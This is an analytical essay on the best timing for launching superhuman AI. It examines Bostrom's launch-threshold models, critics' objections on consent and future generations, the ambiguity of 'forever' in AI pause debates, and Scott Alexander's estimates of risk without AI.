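The threshold formula contains no calendar year. If superhuman AI first became possible in 2080, and people then had 40 years left on average and research still removed 10% of the risk each year, they should launch when the risk fell to the same 18.6%. Running the model again later doesn't restart the wait. If it gives a wait of three years now, it will give two years a year from now, because the risk will have fallen and the threshold won't have changed. This answers a commenter's worry that the model would give the same wait each time and so postpone the launch for ever.

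The formula does contain a human lifespan, in *m*₀. If people had 400 years left to live instead of 40, the threshold would drop from 18.6% to 1.7%, and a starting risk of 20% would justify a wait of 24 years instead of eight months. The threshold also differs between individuals. Somebody with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 48%, while somebody with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. If the risk today were 20%, the first person would want to launch immediately and the second to wait four years.

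Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. He expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain most from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors launching sooner. Someone who thinks that life beyond about seventy adds little should favor launching later, since the young would risk their normal share of years for little gain. Bostrom doubts that view and suspects that people hold it because old age now brings pain and loneliness, which the AI is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up no more than a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

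A distant arrival date leaves the threshold alone but reduces what people now alive have at stake. Under the model's constant death rate, 78% of them would survive for another 10 years, 29% for 50 years and 8% for 100. We can use the formula to compare a perfectly safe launch with no launch at all for the three dates used earlier:

| | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive who survive to the launch | 88% | 29% | about 4 in a million |
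| Average gain in life expectancy for people now alive | 1,200 years | 390 years | 2 days |
| Gain from launching one year sooner | 30 years | 10 years | about an hour |
| Launch threshold with 10% yearly progress | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |

The bottom row doesn't change because the threshold depends only on people who survive until the launch. Those who die earlier neither gain from a safer launch nor lose from a later one. But the numbers in the other rows shrink, so people now alive have less reason to care whether the launch happens.

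The constant death rate is also a poor description of the next few years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, about 0.75% of the world's 8.2 billion people, whereas in his model 2.5% of them die in the first year. Both rates can be consistent with an average of 40 remaining years, because most real deaths come late. But with a death rate of 0.75%, the threshold falls to 6%, and the best wait from a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. So even someone who cares only about living people, and accepts everything else in the model, has much less reason to hurry than you would think from the published table. Bostrom does advise readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

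Someone who cares about humanity's survival can use almost the same formula. For them the risk of waiting is *h*, the yearly chance that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation first, and the best threshold is *h*/(*h* + *k*). If *h* is 0.1% a year, the higher of the two baseline risks considered earlier, the threshold is about 0.9%, and a starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of 29 years. This threshold is lower than the one for people now alive because civilisation is much less likely to be destroyed in a given year than a person is to die.

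Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against background risks in this way, and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles, so sharing safety techniques may not always make the world safer. If a technique made the danger acceptable to a selfish developer, that developer might launch when a more public-spirited one would still wait.

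### Impatience, inspection and other cures

The calculations so far count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year, but many people care less about distant years, even their own. If they discount each year by 3%, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 years at full value, and 40 expected years are worth 18. The now-or-never limit then falls from 97% to 44%. In the waiting model, discounting at a rate ρ adds ρ to the denominator of the threshold formula, so people should wait until the risk is lower.

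Bostrom then adds two further adjustments. He supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and that people are somewhat averse to risk, so a tenth extra century matters less to them than the first. With research removing 10% of the risk each year, the best delays are:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic waiting model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
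| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting and better lives after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| With discounting, better lives and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The more superhuman AI would improve people's lives, the more they lose by waiting. But even an unlimited improvement wouldn't justify launching regardless of the risk, because people must survive the launch to benefit. With 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress, the risk threshold for launching cannot rise above about 34%.

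The delays are all fairly short compared with the centuries that the long-run argument could allow. They are short partly because of the rate of safety progress Bostrom assumes. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes only 1% of it each year, someone who discounts at 3% should wait 29 years, and if research removes nothing, they should never launch.

Steady progress is unrealistic, because researchers can't test a system that doesn't exist. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time before anybody has AGI and a pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects rapid progress at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the real system and use its help. In his main scenarios, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and 25% a year for the next year, after which progress slows.

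The best length for a pause depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, just long enough to collect the rapid safety gains. If AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, the best pause would be about nine months. At ten years away, it would be less than four months, because researchers would have done more of the safety work before AGI arrived.

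When Bostrom also lets people choose the arrival date, the results favour hurrying much more strongly. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. The best plan is then to build it immediately, study it for 1.3 years, and launch it about 8.7 years before it would otherwise have arrived, when the risk would be about 10%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he warns that a pause could become a permanent ban and says his models don't imply any particular policy.

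The advice to hurry towards AGI depends heavily on the burst of safety progress. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect one, but he chose the rates of 70% and 25% only to illustrate the idea. People would also need to study a dangerous system without losing control of it, and then pause for 1.3 years while competitors caught up. If they skipped the pause, arriving sooner would only mean launching at a higher risk.

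Another model adds safety tests. The people in charge don't know how dangerous their system is, and each test gives them some evidence. They do best to launch early if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 23% to 21%. In another, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Such a rule helps only if they would follow it after a bad result.

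Medical advances made without superintelligence could also change the best time to launch. If they cut everyone's death rate to 1/1,400, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁, and the basic threshold would be zero. People would have no reason to launch while research could still make AI safer. In Bostrom's fuller model, discounting and the hope of better lives still give them some reason to launch, but they wait longer. If AGI is available today with a 50% risk, the lower death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also discount at 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is about 15 years.

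Bostrom points out that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch superhuman AI in 50 years, because most of them could expect to be alive at launch. A commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of AI safety in great detail. That criticism seems fair, particularly for distant arrival dates, which give biologists more time to find a cure for ageing first. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait, and that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

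The world could become more dangerous instead. Near-AGI systems might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. If the death rate doubled once AGI was available, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

### What people now alive care about

A count of healthy years leaves out some things that most people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on the forum that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He argued that Bostrom, in the surgery analogy, decides when the patient should have the operation without asking what the patient wants.

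Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting stance as only one part of a more plausible view, or as one party in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each get some say. He also thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for her sake. He said that people's wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

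The reply about relatives works only for relatives who already exist. A wish that humanity should continue after one's death has no obvious opposing wish to offset it. Living people hold this wish, so a person-affecting view that counts their wishes as well as their health would have to include it.

Even a modest concern for future generations can push the best launch date back by years. A commenter reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for their sake. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, purely self-interested people do best to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The less selfish people wait 11 years and still expect 1,008, while the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. The best launch date moved at least four years later in every case in Bostrom's basic table. The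 delay reduces the risk only if safety research makes progress.

It isn't clear how many people would make that sacrifice. A commenter who defended the paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked an unqualified question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. They also noted that people spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and have fewer children than they used to. Another commenter pointed to climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste, where officials plan for times long after their own deaths. None of this settles how much of a 1,400-year life people would trade for humanity's survival, because no ordinary decision involves a choice like that.

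Some readers rejected the project altogether. One argued that the answer follows directly from the moral premise, because if only the present generation matters and only AI can save it from death, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. The commenter added that if an earlier generation had reasoned this way, it would have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

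Under the now-or-never model, a gamble with less than a 3% chance of success isn't worth taking, so medieval kings would not have been justified in betting the world on an alchemist. But if the alchemist's chance of success had been high enough, they would have been justified in accepting a 90% chance that none of us would ever exist. Someone who finds that outrageous is rejecting the premise that future people don't count, and changing the death rates or the pace of research won't resolve that objection.

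Bostrom gave two reasons for his choice of premise. Philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without endorsing it, as he had done with the impersonal view in his earlier papers. He also thinks governments act more like agents of their existing citizens than like neutral guardians of everyone who might ever live. The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. A politician who heard that everyone would become infertile but otherwise live happily would surely call it a catastrophe. That seems right, and it suggests that most governments hold some mixture of the two views. Even a mixture that gave far more weight to people now alive could justify much longer delays, as the rerun with a 10% sacrifice shows.

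Another objection to the now-or-never model starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter inferred that, on this model, killing 97% of people to give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years would be as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The first proposal is plainly monstrous, but it is still better than the second for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the survivors could have children.

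Bostrom replied that his later models include some of the considerations missing from the first. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the consequences are identical, and that some people object to the inequality between those who live and those who die. These two points may explain why the killing seems worse, but they don't make the gamble with everyone's life look better. The later models still imply that launching is right in some cases where the risk is about 20%.

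### Who agreed to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom says nothing about getting the whole of humanity's consent to superintelligence, even though a heart patient signs a consent form before an operation. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

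Haggstrom doubts that people now alive would consent to the risk. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would refuse even 1% and find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to insist that such people are confused about their own interests and should want the longer life, and especially bad if this paternalism exposes them to a 95% risk of death.

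Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which he can advance the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when attacked, retreat to the modest claim that this follows if we consider only people now alive. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for first publishing the case for hurrying and leaving the impersonal analysis for a future that may never come. He fears that policymakers and the heads of AI companies will take the paper literally.

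Bostrom states his restriction openly in the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and repeats it in the introduction and conclusion. But his conclusion also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that it is appropriate only on one moral view, so a hurried reader could easily miss the condition.

His answer to Kulveit also applies to consent. A patient who has the final decision may still want somebody to work out the odds, and one can study the odds for humanity without settling who should decide. That defends the calculation but doesn't answer Haggstrom's demand that the people at risk agree to the risk. Their agreement matters as much in 500 years as in five, and a favourable life expectancy can't replace it at either date.

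### One per cent a year

In 2025, before Bostrom's paper appeared, people on an online forum argued about a simpler rule for the same tradeoff. The rule is to slow AI down only if each year of delay reduces the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Someone who counts only people now alive might find this reasonable, because a little under 1% of them die each year.

One commenter thought the rule would be disastrous, because anyone who followed it consistently would accept at least a 1% chance of extinction each year in exchange for faster progress, and humanity would more likely than not be extinct within a century. The arithmetic is correct if people take a new 1% risk every year, since the chance of surviving a hundred such risks is about 37%. The commenter admitted that the case for slowing down would be much weaker if future people didn't matter, but thought the current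 rush towards AGI would probably be foolish even then.

Another commenter replied that people would make the trade only once. The rule is about how long to delay a single launch. If the launch goes well, someone who wanted as many living people as possible to reach the age of 1,000 would have no reason to risk extinction again, because people would already have their long lives. If it goes badly, nobody is left to take further risks. The reply seems correct as long as superhuman AI is the only technology that offers such a trade, which the commenter expected to be roughly true.

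The same commenter argued that the rule would still allow developers to pause for about ten years before building vastly superhuman AI, and to use AIs at or slightly below the level of the best human experts to work on safety. To satisfy the rule, the pause would have to remove more than ten percentage points of risk. At McAleese's guess of one point a year, it would only just break even, but the commenter expected the AIs' help to reduce risk faster than that, and thought the AIs might also prevent some of the deaths that would otherwise occur during the pause. The commenter saw only about a 7% chance that the world would spend and delay as much as the rule justifies.

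The rule would support the very long pauses MIRI often discusses only if the danger is extremely high. A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so under the rule it can't last more years than there are percentage points of risk at the start. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could accept a wait of at most 20 years. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of a century, even if they cared only about people now alive.

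## What do "never" and "forever" mean in these arguments?

A halt lasting most of a century would outlast nearly every adult now alive. Somebody of sixty might call that forever, while somebody who thinks in millions of years might call it short. In the dispute over superhuman AI, people use "forever", "never", "permanent" and "indefinite" for at least four kinds of halt:

- *Always*: the halt is in force at every future time.
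- *Open-ended*: nobody has fixed a date for lifting it.
- *Beyond our lifetimes*: it lasts longer than anyone now alive will live.
- *Past the point of no return*: it lasts until something happens that makes it impossible to reverse.

A ban that ends on schedule after 150 years would last beyond our lifetimes, but it would be neither open-ended nor permanent. A ban meant to last ten years would become irreversible if a pandemic killed everyone in the ninth year.

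### The four meanings in print

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an *always* ban in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that their bill would "permanently prohibit" superintelligence and "temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI systems. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause ends once a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules, but no condition is given for ending the ban. This contrast strongly suggests that "permanently" means always. The ban would also cover AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would rule out AGI too.

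A later Congress could repeal such a law, and the bill's supporters may not all want it to last. Sanders summed up his case as "slow it down", which describes a delay better than a permanent prohibition. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which is a reason to pass the ban now but not to keep it in 2200.

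In *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, Colbourn (2023) called for a halt that was "indefinite (i.e. a stop)", lasting until nearly all experts agreed that AI posed no threat to human survival, or until the world voted to resume. This is an *open-ended* halt, because it has conditions for ending but no date. It would last forever if neither condition were ever met. He had written "indefinite global pause" in a draft, but decided that "stop (and restart when safe)" was cleaner. Without the words in brackets, "stop" might well sound more final than "pause". Colbourn also suggested that perhaps humanity should not build AGI at all, so readers could reasonably take him to want a permanent ban.

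The forum writer wolajacy (2026) says in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", echoing Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. But if somebody builds superintelligence in 2200, everyone alive today will probably have died anyway. The warning makes sense only if "no one builds it" means that no one builds it in time for us, which is the *beyond our lifetimes* meaning.

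*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) describes a halt that goes *past the point of no return*. A world government enforces the halt for centuries, until its citizens come to see technological standstill as natural and desirable. Some other catastrophe might then kill everybody, or people might evolve into a different species. Barnett doesn't find this particularly plausible. But in his scenario, nobody has to decide at the start that the halt should last forever. It becomes permanent because people stop wanting to lift it, and eventually there may be nobody left to do so.

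### What "not" applies to

"We should not ban AI forever" is ambiguous even if everyone agrees that "forever" means always. The speaker may oppose a permanent ban, if "not" applies to the whole phrase "ban AI forever", or any ban at any time, if "not" applies only to "ban AI".

The philosopher Arthur Prior developed a notation, from the 1950s onwards, that separates the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) gives his two symbols for the future. G means "it will always be the case that", and F means "it will at some time be the case that". We also need ¬, which means "it is not the case that", and a letter *b* for the sentence "a ban on AI is in force". Someone who says that we should not ban AI forever may want either of these to be true:

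- ¬G*b*: it is not the case that a ban will always be in force. (No ban should be permanent.)
- G¬*b*: it will always be the case that no ban is in force. (There should never be a ban.)

To say that something will happen at some time is to deny that it will always fail to happen, so in Prior's notation F*p* is equivalent to ¬G¬*p* for any sentence *p*. If we replace *p* with ¬*b*, then F¬*b* is equivalent to ¬G¬¬*b*, which simplifies to ¬G*b*. So "no ban should be permanent" means only that there should be some future time without a ban.

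Now suppose that governments ban AI for the next fifty years and then lift the ban for good. In year 51 no ban is in force, so G*b* is false and ¬G*b* is true. But a ban is in force next year, so G¬*b* is false. Someone who only wants no ban to be permanent can therefore support this one, while someone who wants there never to be a ban must oppose it. Other policies give these results:

| Policy | ¬G*b*: no permanent ban | G¬*b*: never a ban |
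|---|---|---|
| No ban | true | true |
| Ban for 50 years | true | false |
| Ban for 10,000 years | true | false |
| Ban that never ends | false | false |

As the third row shows, denying that a ban will be permanent excludes very little. A ban that lapsed for one afternoon and then resumed forever would also make ¬G*b* true. A speaker who wants the ban to end permanently needs FG¬*b*, which means that from some time on, there is no ban.

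Even that falls short of the eventual claim, because lifting a ban doesn't ensure that anyone builds superhuman AI. A person could dislike all permanent laws and still not want superhuman AI. If *s* stands for "somebody builds superhuman AI", a supporter of the eventual claim wants F*s*, and "never building it" is G¬*s*. Even without a ban, humanity might never build it, for instance because a war destroyed the chip factories and nobody could replace them.

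What the ban applies to also matters. A commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* wanted restrictions to continue "forever" on any system that wasn't rigorously provably safe. That is an *always* rule, but if somebody proved next year that a superhuman AI was safe, the rule would let them build it. The commenter also wanted people to build safe, effectively superhuman AI systems once anybody knew how, so summarizing this view as "restrictions on AI, forever" would get it almost backwards.

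### Which times people have in mind

In ordinary speech, "always" rarely covers all of time. *Domain Restriction* (Feinmann, 2021) gives the example of John, who orders a café crème every time he visits the Café de Flore but never orders one when he visits the Café Oberkampf. "John always orders café crème" is true if a waiter at the Flore says it and false if a waiter at the Oberkampf does. Each waiter means "always when he comes here", and listeners understand this without hearing the extra words. On the linguist Kai von Fintel's account, words such as "every" and "always" come with a hidden restriction that the context fills in.

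"Never" and "forever" are flexible in the same way. A minister who promises that "this government will never ban AI" means during its time in office, and nobody would accuse her of lying if a different government banned it forty years later. The *beyond our lifetimes* meaning could well arise like this, when people limit "forever" to the years they or their listeners might live to see.

The fifty-year ban was compatible with "no ban should be permanent" because G covered the whole future, including year 51. But if the conversation is only about the next fifty years, that ban is in force at every time under discussion, so a speaker who opposes banning AI "forever" opposes it too. Two people could therefore agree on the sentence, and even on where the "not" goes, but vote differently on the ban.

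Listeners also have to work out which time a speaker means in sentences without words like "always". The LibreTexts chapter *Tense relates Topic Time to the Time of Utterance* takes an example from the linguist Barbara Partee, in which a wife says to her husband as they drive away from home, "I didn't turn off the stove." She means that she didn't turn it off just before they left. She doesn't mean that she has never turned it off, or that at some past moment she wasn't turning it off, which is true of everybody. The linguist Wolfgang Klein calls the period a speaker is talking about the "topic time", and here the husband gets it from the situation.

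"We should build superhuman AI" doesn't give a time either. It could mean that we should build it at some future time, however distant. But listeners look for a topic time, and in a debate about a bill before Congress or next year's AI models, the obvious one is the next few years. People who hear a call to hurry are interpreting the sentence as they would most others, so a speaker who has the next thousand years in mind needs to say so.

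### Why listeners hear "soon"

Listeners also consider why somebody is making a remark at all. In the opening example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. Barb hasn't said she isn't going, but Alan will understand that she means it, because otherwise her reply wouldn't answer his question. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this kind of meaning a conversational implicature.

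Suppose somebody asks whether Congress should pause AI development, and someone replies, "Humanity has to build superintelligence some day." Taken literally, this doesn't answer the question, because "some day" could come after the pause. But the listener assumes the speaker meant to answer, and concludes that the speaker opposes the pause. The speaker hasn't predicted when superintelligence will arrive or expressed a wish to hurry, but will seem to have done both in that context.

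"Not forever" can suggest support for a temporary ban or opposition to any ban, depending on the question it answers. When people say that some athletes smoke, they usually imply that not all do, because a speaker who knew that all athletes smoked would normally say so. Similarly, someone who is asked how long a ban should last and answers "not forever" seems to accept a ban for a while. But if the question was whether to ban AI at all, "We shouldn't ban AI forever" sounds like a no.

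Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words. Barb could have said that she might be able to leave work early, and an advocate of superhuman AI could say "some day, and I'd support a fifty-year pause first". If they don't, it may be unclear who is responsible for the misunderstanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a speaker implies from what a hearer infers. A critic might reasonably infer that an advocate wants to rush and still be wrong. But an advocate who wants the pause defeated and talks only about the far future is implying something without saying it. Similarly, if Barb knew that she was going to the party, her answer would have been misleading even if she did have to work.

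"Forever" can also be an exaggeration. When somebody complains that a bus is taking forever, we know they are exaggerating because the claim is obviously false. We can't tell as easily when somebody talks about banning AI forever, because some people do propose permanent bans.

### Four sentences from the debate

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the title question of *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, which is about the worldwide monitoring that a ban on superintelligence would need. Taken literally, this means the monitoring must end at some point. They expect that eventually researchers will find much cheaper ways of building AI or some rogue group will get round the ban. They also say that monitoring "shouldn't last forever" even if it could, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. Someone could accept either claim without the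 other, for example by wanting a permanent ban but believing that it can't last.

A ban can last fifty years without being permanent, so a reader who stops at "No" would be wrong to infer that a ban would be pointless, or that Yudkowsky and Soares secretly want superintelligence soon. They want time for biotechnology to produce much more intelligent human researchers, who might manage the step to superintelligence safely, and they discuss holding it off for "multiple decades". A clearer answer would have been: "We couldn't keep up a ban for all time, and we shouldn't, but we should try to keep one up for decades."

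Barnett's essay defines an "indefinite pause" as legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI "for more than 10 years beyond the counterfactual under laissez-faire" and have "no fixed, predictable expiration date (without necessarily lasting forever)". By advanced AI he means AGI that costs under $25 per hour of thinking. He gives a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose such a pause.

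Taken literally, then, an indefinite pause is a delay of at least 10 years with no set end date. Barnett measures the delay from the time when advanced AI would have spread without the restrictions, so the definition doesn't depend on any forecast. If advanced AI would otherwise have spread in 5 years, an indefinite pause holds it back until at least year 15. If it would have taken 50 or 500 years, the pause holds it back until at least year 60 or 510.

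Many readers will nevertheless take "indefinite" to mean permanent. Barnett makes this more likely by mentioning MacAskill's suggestion that humanity might reflect for "a million years" before ambitious and irreversible projects, and by ending with the danger that nobody ever builds AI. The definition doesn't settle the factual question of whether open-ended halts tend to become permanent. An unambiguous version would be "a legal halt that delays advanced AI by more than ten years and has no end date, whether or not it ever ends".

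Barnett and one commenter also disagreed about what "pause" meant. The commenter said Barnett was taking the word too literally, because the people he was answering wanted to stop only the most dangerous systems until developers could show that they were safe. Barnett replied that tens of thousands of people had signed a letter calling for a pause, that many had asked for an "indefinite" one, and that it was reasonable to take them at their word. Both had a point, though people who sign a public letter can't expect readers to know which exceptions they have in mind.

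Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, describes opponents who think that the only rational response to AI is to ban it completely "for a prolonged period of time or forever". Because an "or" statement is true if either part is true, the length given here fits even someone who wants a thirty-year ban and would be horrified by a permanent one. But a reader will probably infer that these opponents don't mind which they get, or that they really want a permanent ban, because we don't usually mention a possibility that we think somebody has ruled out. If a friend wants to borrow your car for the weekend, telling people that she wants it "for the weekend or forever" would be true but unfair.

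The difference between a long ban and a permanent one hardly matters for Gyges's own argument. Gyges thinks AI is dangerous in roughly the way that physics and biology are, though perhaps more so, and on that view a complete ban is a mistake whether it lasts thirty years or forever. The difference matters a great deal to someone who accepts the danger but wants superhuman AI eventually, because that person can support a long ban but not a permanent one. The word "completely" could also mislead, since Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban frontier AI development, not every use of AI. A fairer description would be: "Some people want to ban frontier AI development for decades, and others want to ban it and never lift the ban."

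The last example is wolajacy's statement that "never developing superintelligence is a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". Taken literally, it compares two outcomes and mentions no date. Someone could accept it and still want to wait a century for the risk to fall from moderate to small. Most readers will infer that wolajacy wants to go ahead now, and in this case they are right, because wolajacy later writes that "now may be the best chance we'll ever get".

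The urgency comes from a further premise, which wolajacy supplies, that AI progress depends in the short run on investment, and investment depends on momentum. According to wolajacy, a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest, and restarting would be difficult. AI would then advance only through Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing. But if computing kept getting cheaper, superintelligence would take less and less investment to build, and somebody might still build it much later. Unless civilisation itself stalled, a pause would delay superintelligence, and the delay would mean "never" only for people who died before it arrived. A wording that kept to this argument would be: "If we pause now, investors may leave, and superintelligence may come too late for anyone alive today."

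## Do these arguments contain a hidden date?

Wolajacy states the premise about investors explicitly, so a reader who doubts it knows where to object. Other arguments contain dates that are harder to see. In 2023, at the end of a summary of a debate about pausing AI, Scott Alexander wrote that he expected humanity's future to be "short and grim" if it never gets AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, people would more likely than not be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years. By the latter he seems to have meant economic and political ruin.

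In the same paragraph, Alexander rejected building AI as fast as possible, even though 20% is less than 50%. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to the danger of collapse. Whether he was right depends on how fast the other dangers grow.

### The dates in Alexander's passage

The claim about "never" doesn't depend on AI arriving by a particular year. If AI first became possible in 2080, a world that refused to build it would still face the dangers Alexander describes. He thinks humanity will most likely kill itself with synthetic biology. If it doesn't, he expects some mixture of stagnation, authoritarian government, mob rule, collapsing birth rates and "dysgenics" (a supposed decline in inherited abilities) to make the world poorer and its institutions worse.

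The comparison between AI and no AI depends on how likely those dangers are to cause disaster in a given period, though not on a forecast of when AI will arrive. If the 50% chance of disaster were spread over 10,000 years instead of 100, the chance in the next century would be only about 0.7%, and few people would accept a 20% risk from AI to escape it.

Alexander does make such a forecast in passing, though a loose one. He says he doesn't spend much time worrying about the other dangers because they will take a few generations to reach crisis level, and he expects technology to "flip the gameboard well before then". He would have to worry more if AI turned out to be 200 years away, but his view of a world that never gets AI would stay the same.

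### Where the 50% comes from

Alexander linked to six pieces of writing to support his fears about decline. A forum commenter concluded that they fell far short of showing a serious risk of collapse. One was about progress slowing down rather than reversing. Another was about cost disease, the tendency of services such as education to become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, which has coexisted with two centuries of growth. A piece on totalitarianism discussed definitions of democracy and gave no reason to think the danger was rising. According to the commenter, Alexander himself had argued in the piece on birth rates that world population would still be growing slightly in 2100 and that any genetic decline in intelligence would be very small.

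A second commenter pointed out that cost disease results from growth. It happens because productivity rises faster in some industries than in others, so a country could avoid it only if productivity rose at the same rate in every industry or did not rise at all.

These objections weaken the part of the forecast about decline, but not the part about synthetic biology, which Alexander thought was the more likely way for things to end. He didn't say in 2023 how much of the 50% came from synthetic biology. He was more specific in *My AI Opinions* (2026), which gives what he called "fake numbers" for a 30-year pause: a 5% chance that people destroy themselves with biological weapons, 5% for nuclear weapons and 5% for social decline. Together these come to about 14%, or about 40% over a century at the same rate.

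So decline now makes up only a third of the danger, and dismissing it would still leave the other two thirds. Alexander gives no evidence for the new figures either. They are far above the risk of about 8% a century that McAleese put together from Ord's estimates, although Ord counted only existential catastrophes and people might recover from Alexander's social decline.

### What a ten-year pause would cost

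Suppose Alexander's 2023 figure is exactly 50% a century and the danger is the same every year. The cumulative-risk formula then gives a chance of disaster over ten years of 1 − 0.5^(10/100), or about 6.7%. Suppose also that a successful AI would end all the other dangers, and that we care only about whether humanity avoids disaster.

- If people launch AI now at a risk of 20%, the chance of getting through is 80%.
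- If they pause for ten years and then launch at a risk of *p*, the chance is 0.933 × (1 − *p*).

The pause is worthwhile if 0.933 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 0.80, which requires *p* to be below about 14.3%. Someone should therefore want the pause only if they think ten years of research would reduce the risk by at least nearly six percentage points.

A five-year pause would have to bring the risk from AI below 17.2%, and a 30-year pause would have to bring it below 1.5%. A pause longer than about 32 years could not be worthwhile even if it made the AI perfectly safe, because the chance of some other disaster in that time would exceed 20%. The rate of other disasters therefore limits how long a worthwhile pause can be, and calculating that limit doesn't require predicting when AI will arrive.

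But a constant rate doesn't fit what Alexander wrote very well. If the dangers take generations to reach crisis level, most of the 50% risk comes later in the century, and a pause that starts now would fall in some of the safest years. If the yearly danger started at zero and rose steadily, and the total still reached 50% after 100 years, the first ten years would carry a risk of only 0.7%, about a tenth of the earlier figure. The table compares this with some other assumptions.

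| Danger without AI | Cost of a ten-year pause starting now | AI risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a century, the same every year | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| 25% a century, the same every year | 2.8% | 17.7% |
| 8% a century, the same every year | 0.8% | 19.3% |
| 50% a century, rising steadily from zero | 0.7% | 19.4% |

The second row is for someone who thinks half of Alexander's disasters would be declines that people survive. The last two rows are almost the same, although one comes from a fairly hopeful view of the century and the other from a very gloomy one. It hardly matters which view is right for a decision about the next ten years.

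Rising dangers also make the arrival date of AI matter. If the danger is the same every year, ten extra years without AI carry the same risk whenever they come. If it rises steadily, a pause between years 50 and 60 carries a 7.3% risk, and one between years 90 and 100 carries a 12.3% risk. A pause is therefore easier to accept for somebody who expects AI soon than for somebody who expects it late in the century. By the same reasoning, Alexander, who is relaxed about a short pause now, would be much more worried about one in 2080.

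He does favour short pauses. In *My AI Opinions* he writes that five-year ones "seem like no-brainers", and that a 30-year pause would probably also be an improvement, partly because it might prevent lesser catastrophes such as a dictatorship. At his 2026 rates, a five-year pause loses about 2.5%, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI from 20% to below 17.9%. That seems easy, since he thinks a very good alignment team with years to work would face a risk 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre team in a hurry. But he also says that a pause might help alignment "a little" and that its main effect would be to delay the moment of reckoning. If "a little" means less than two percentage points, improved survival alone doesn't justify even the five-year pause, and he would need to count its other benefits or be more hopeful about what researchers can do in five years.

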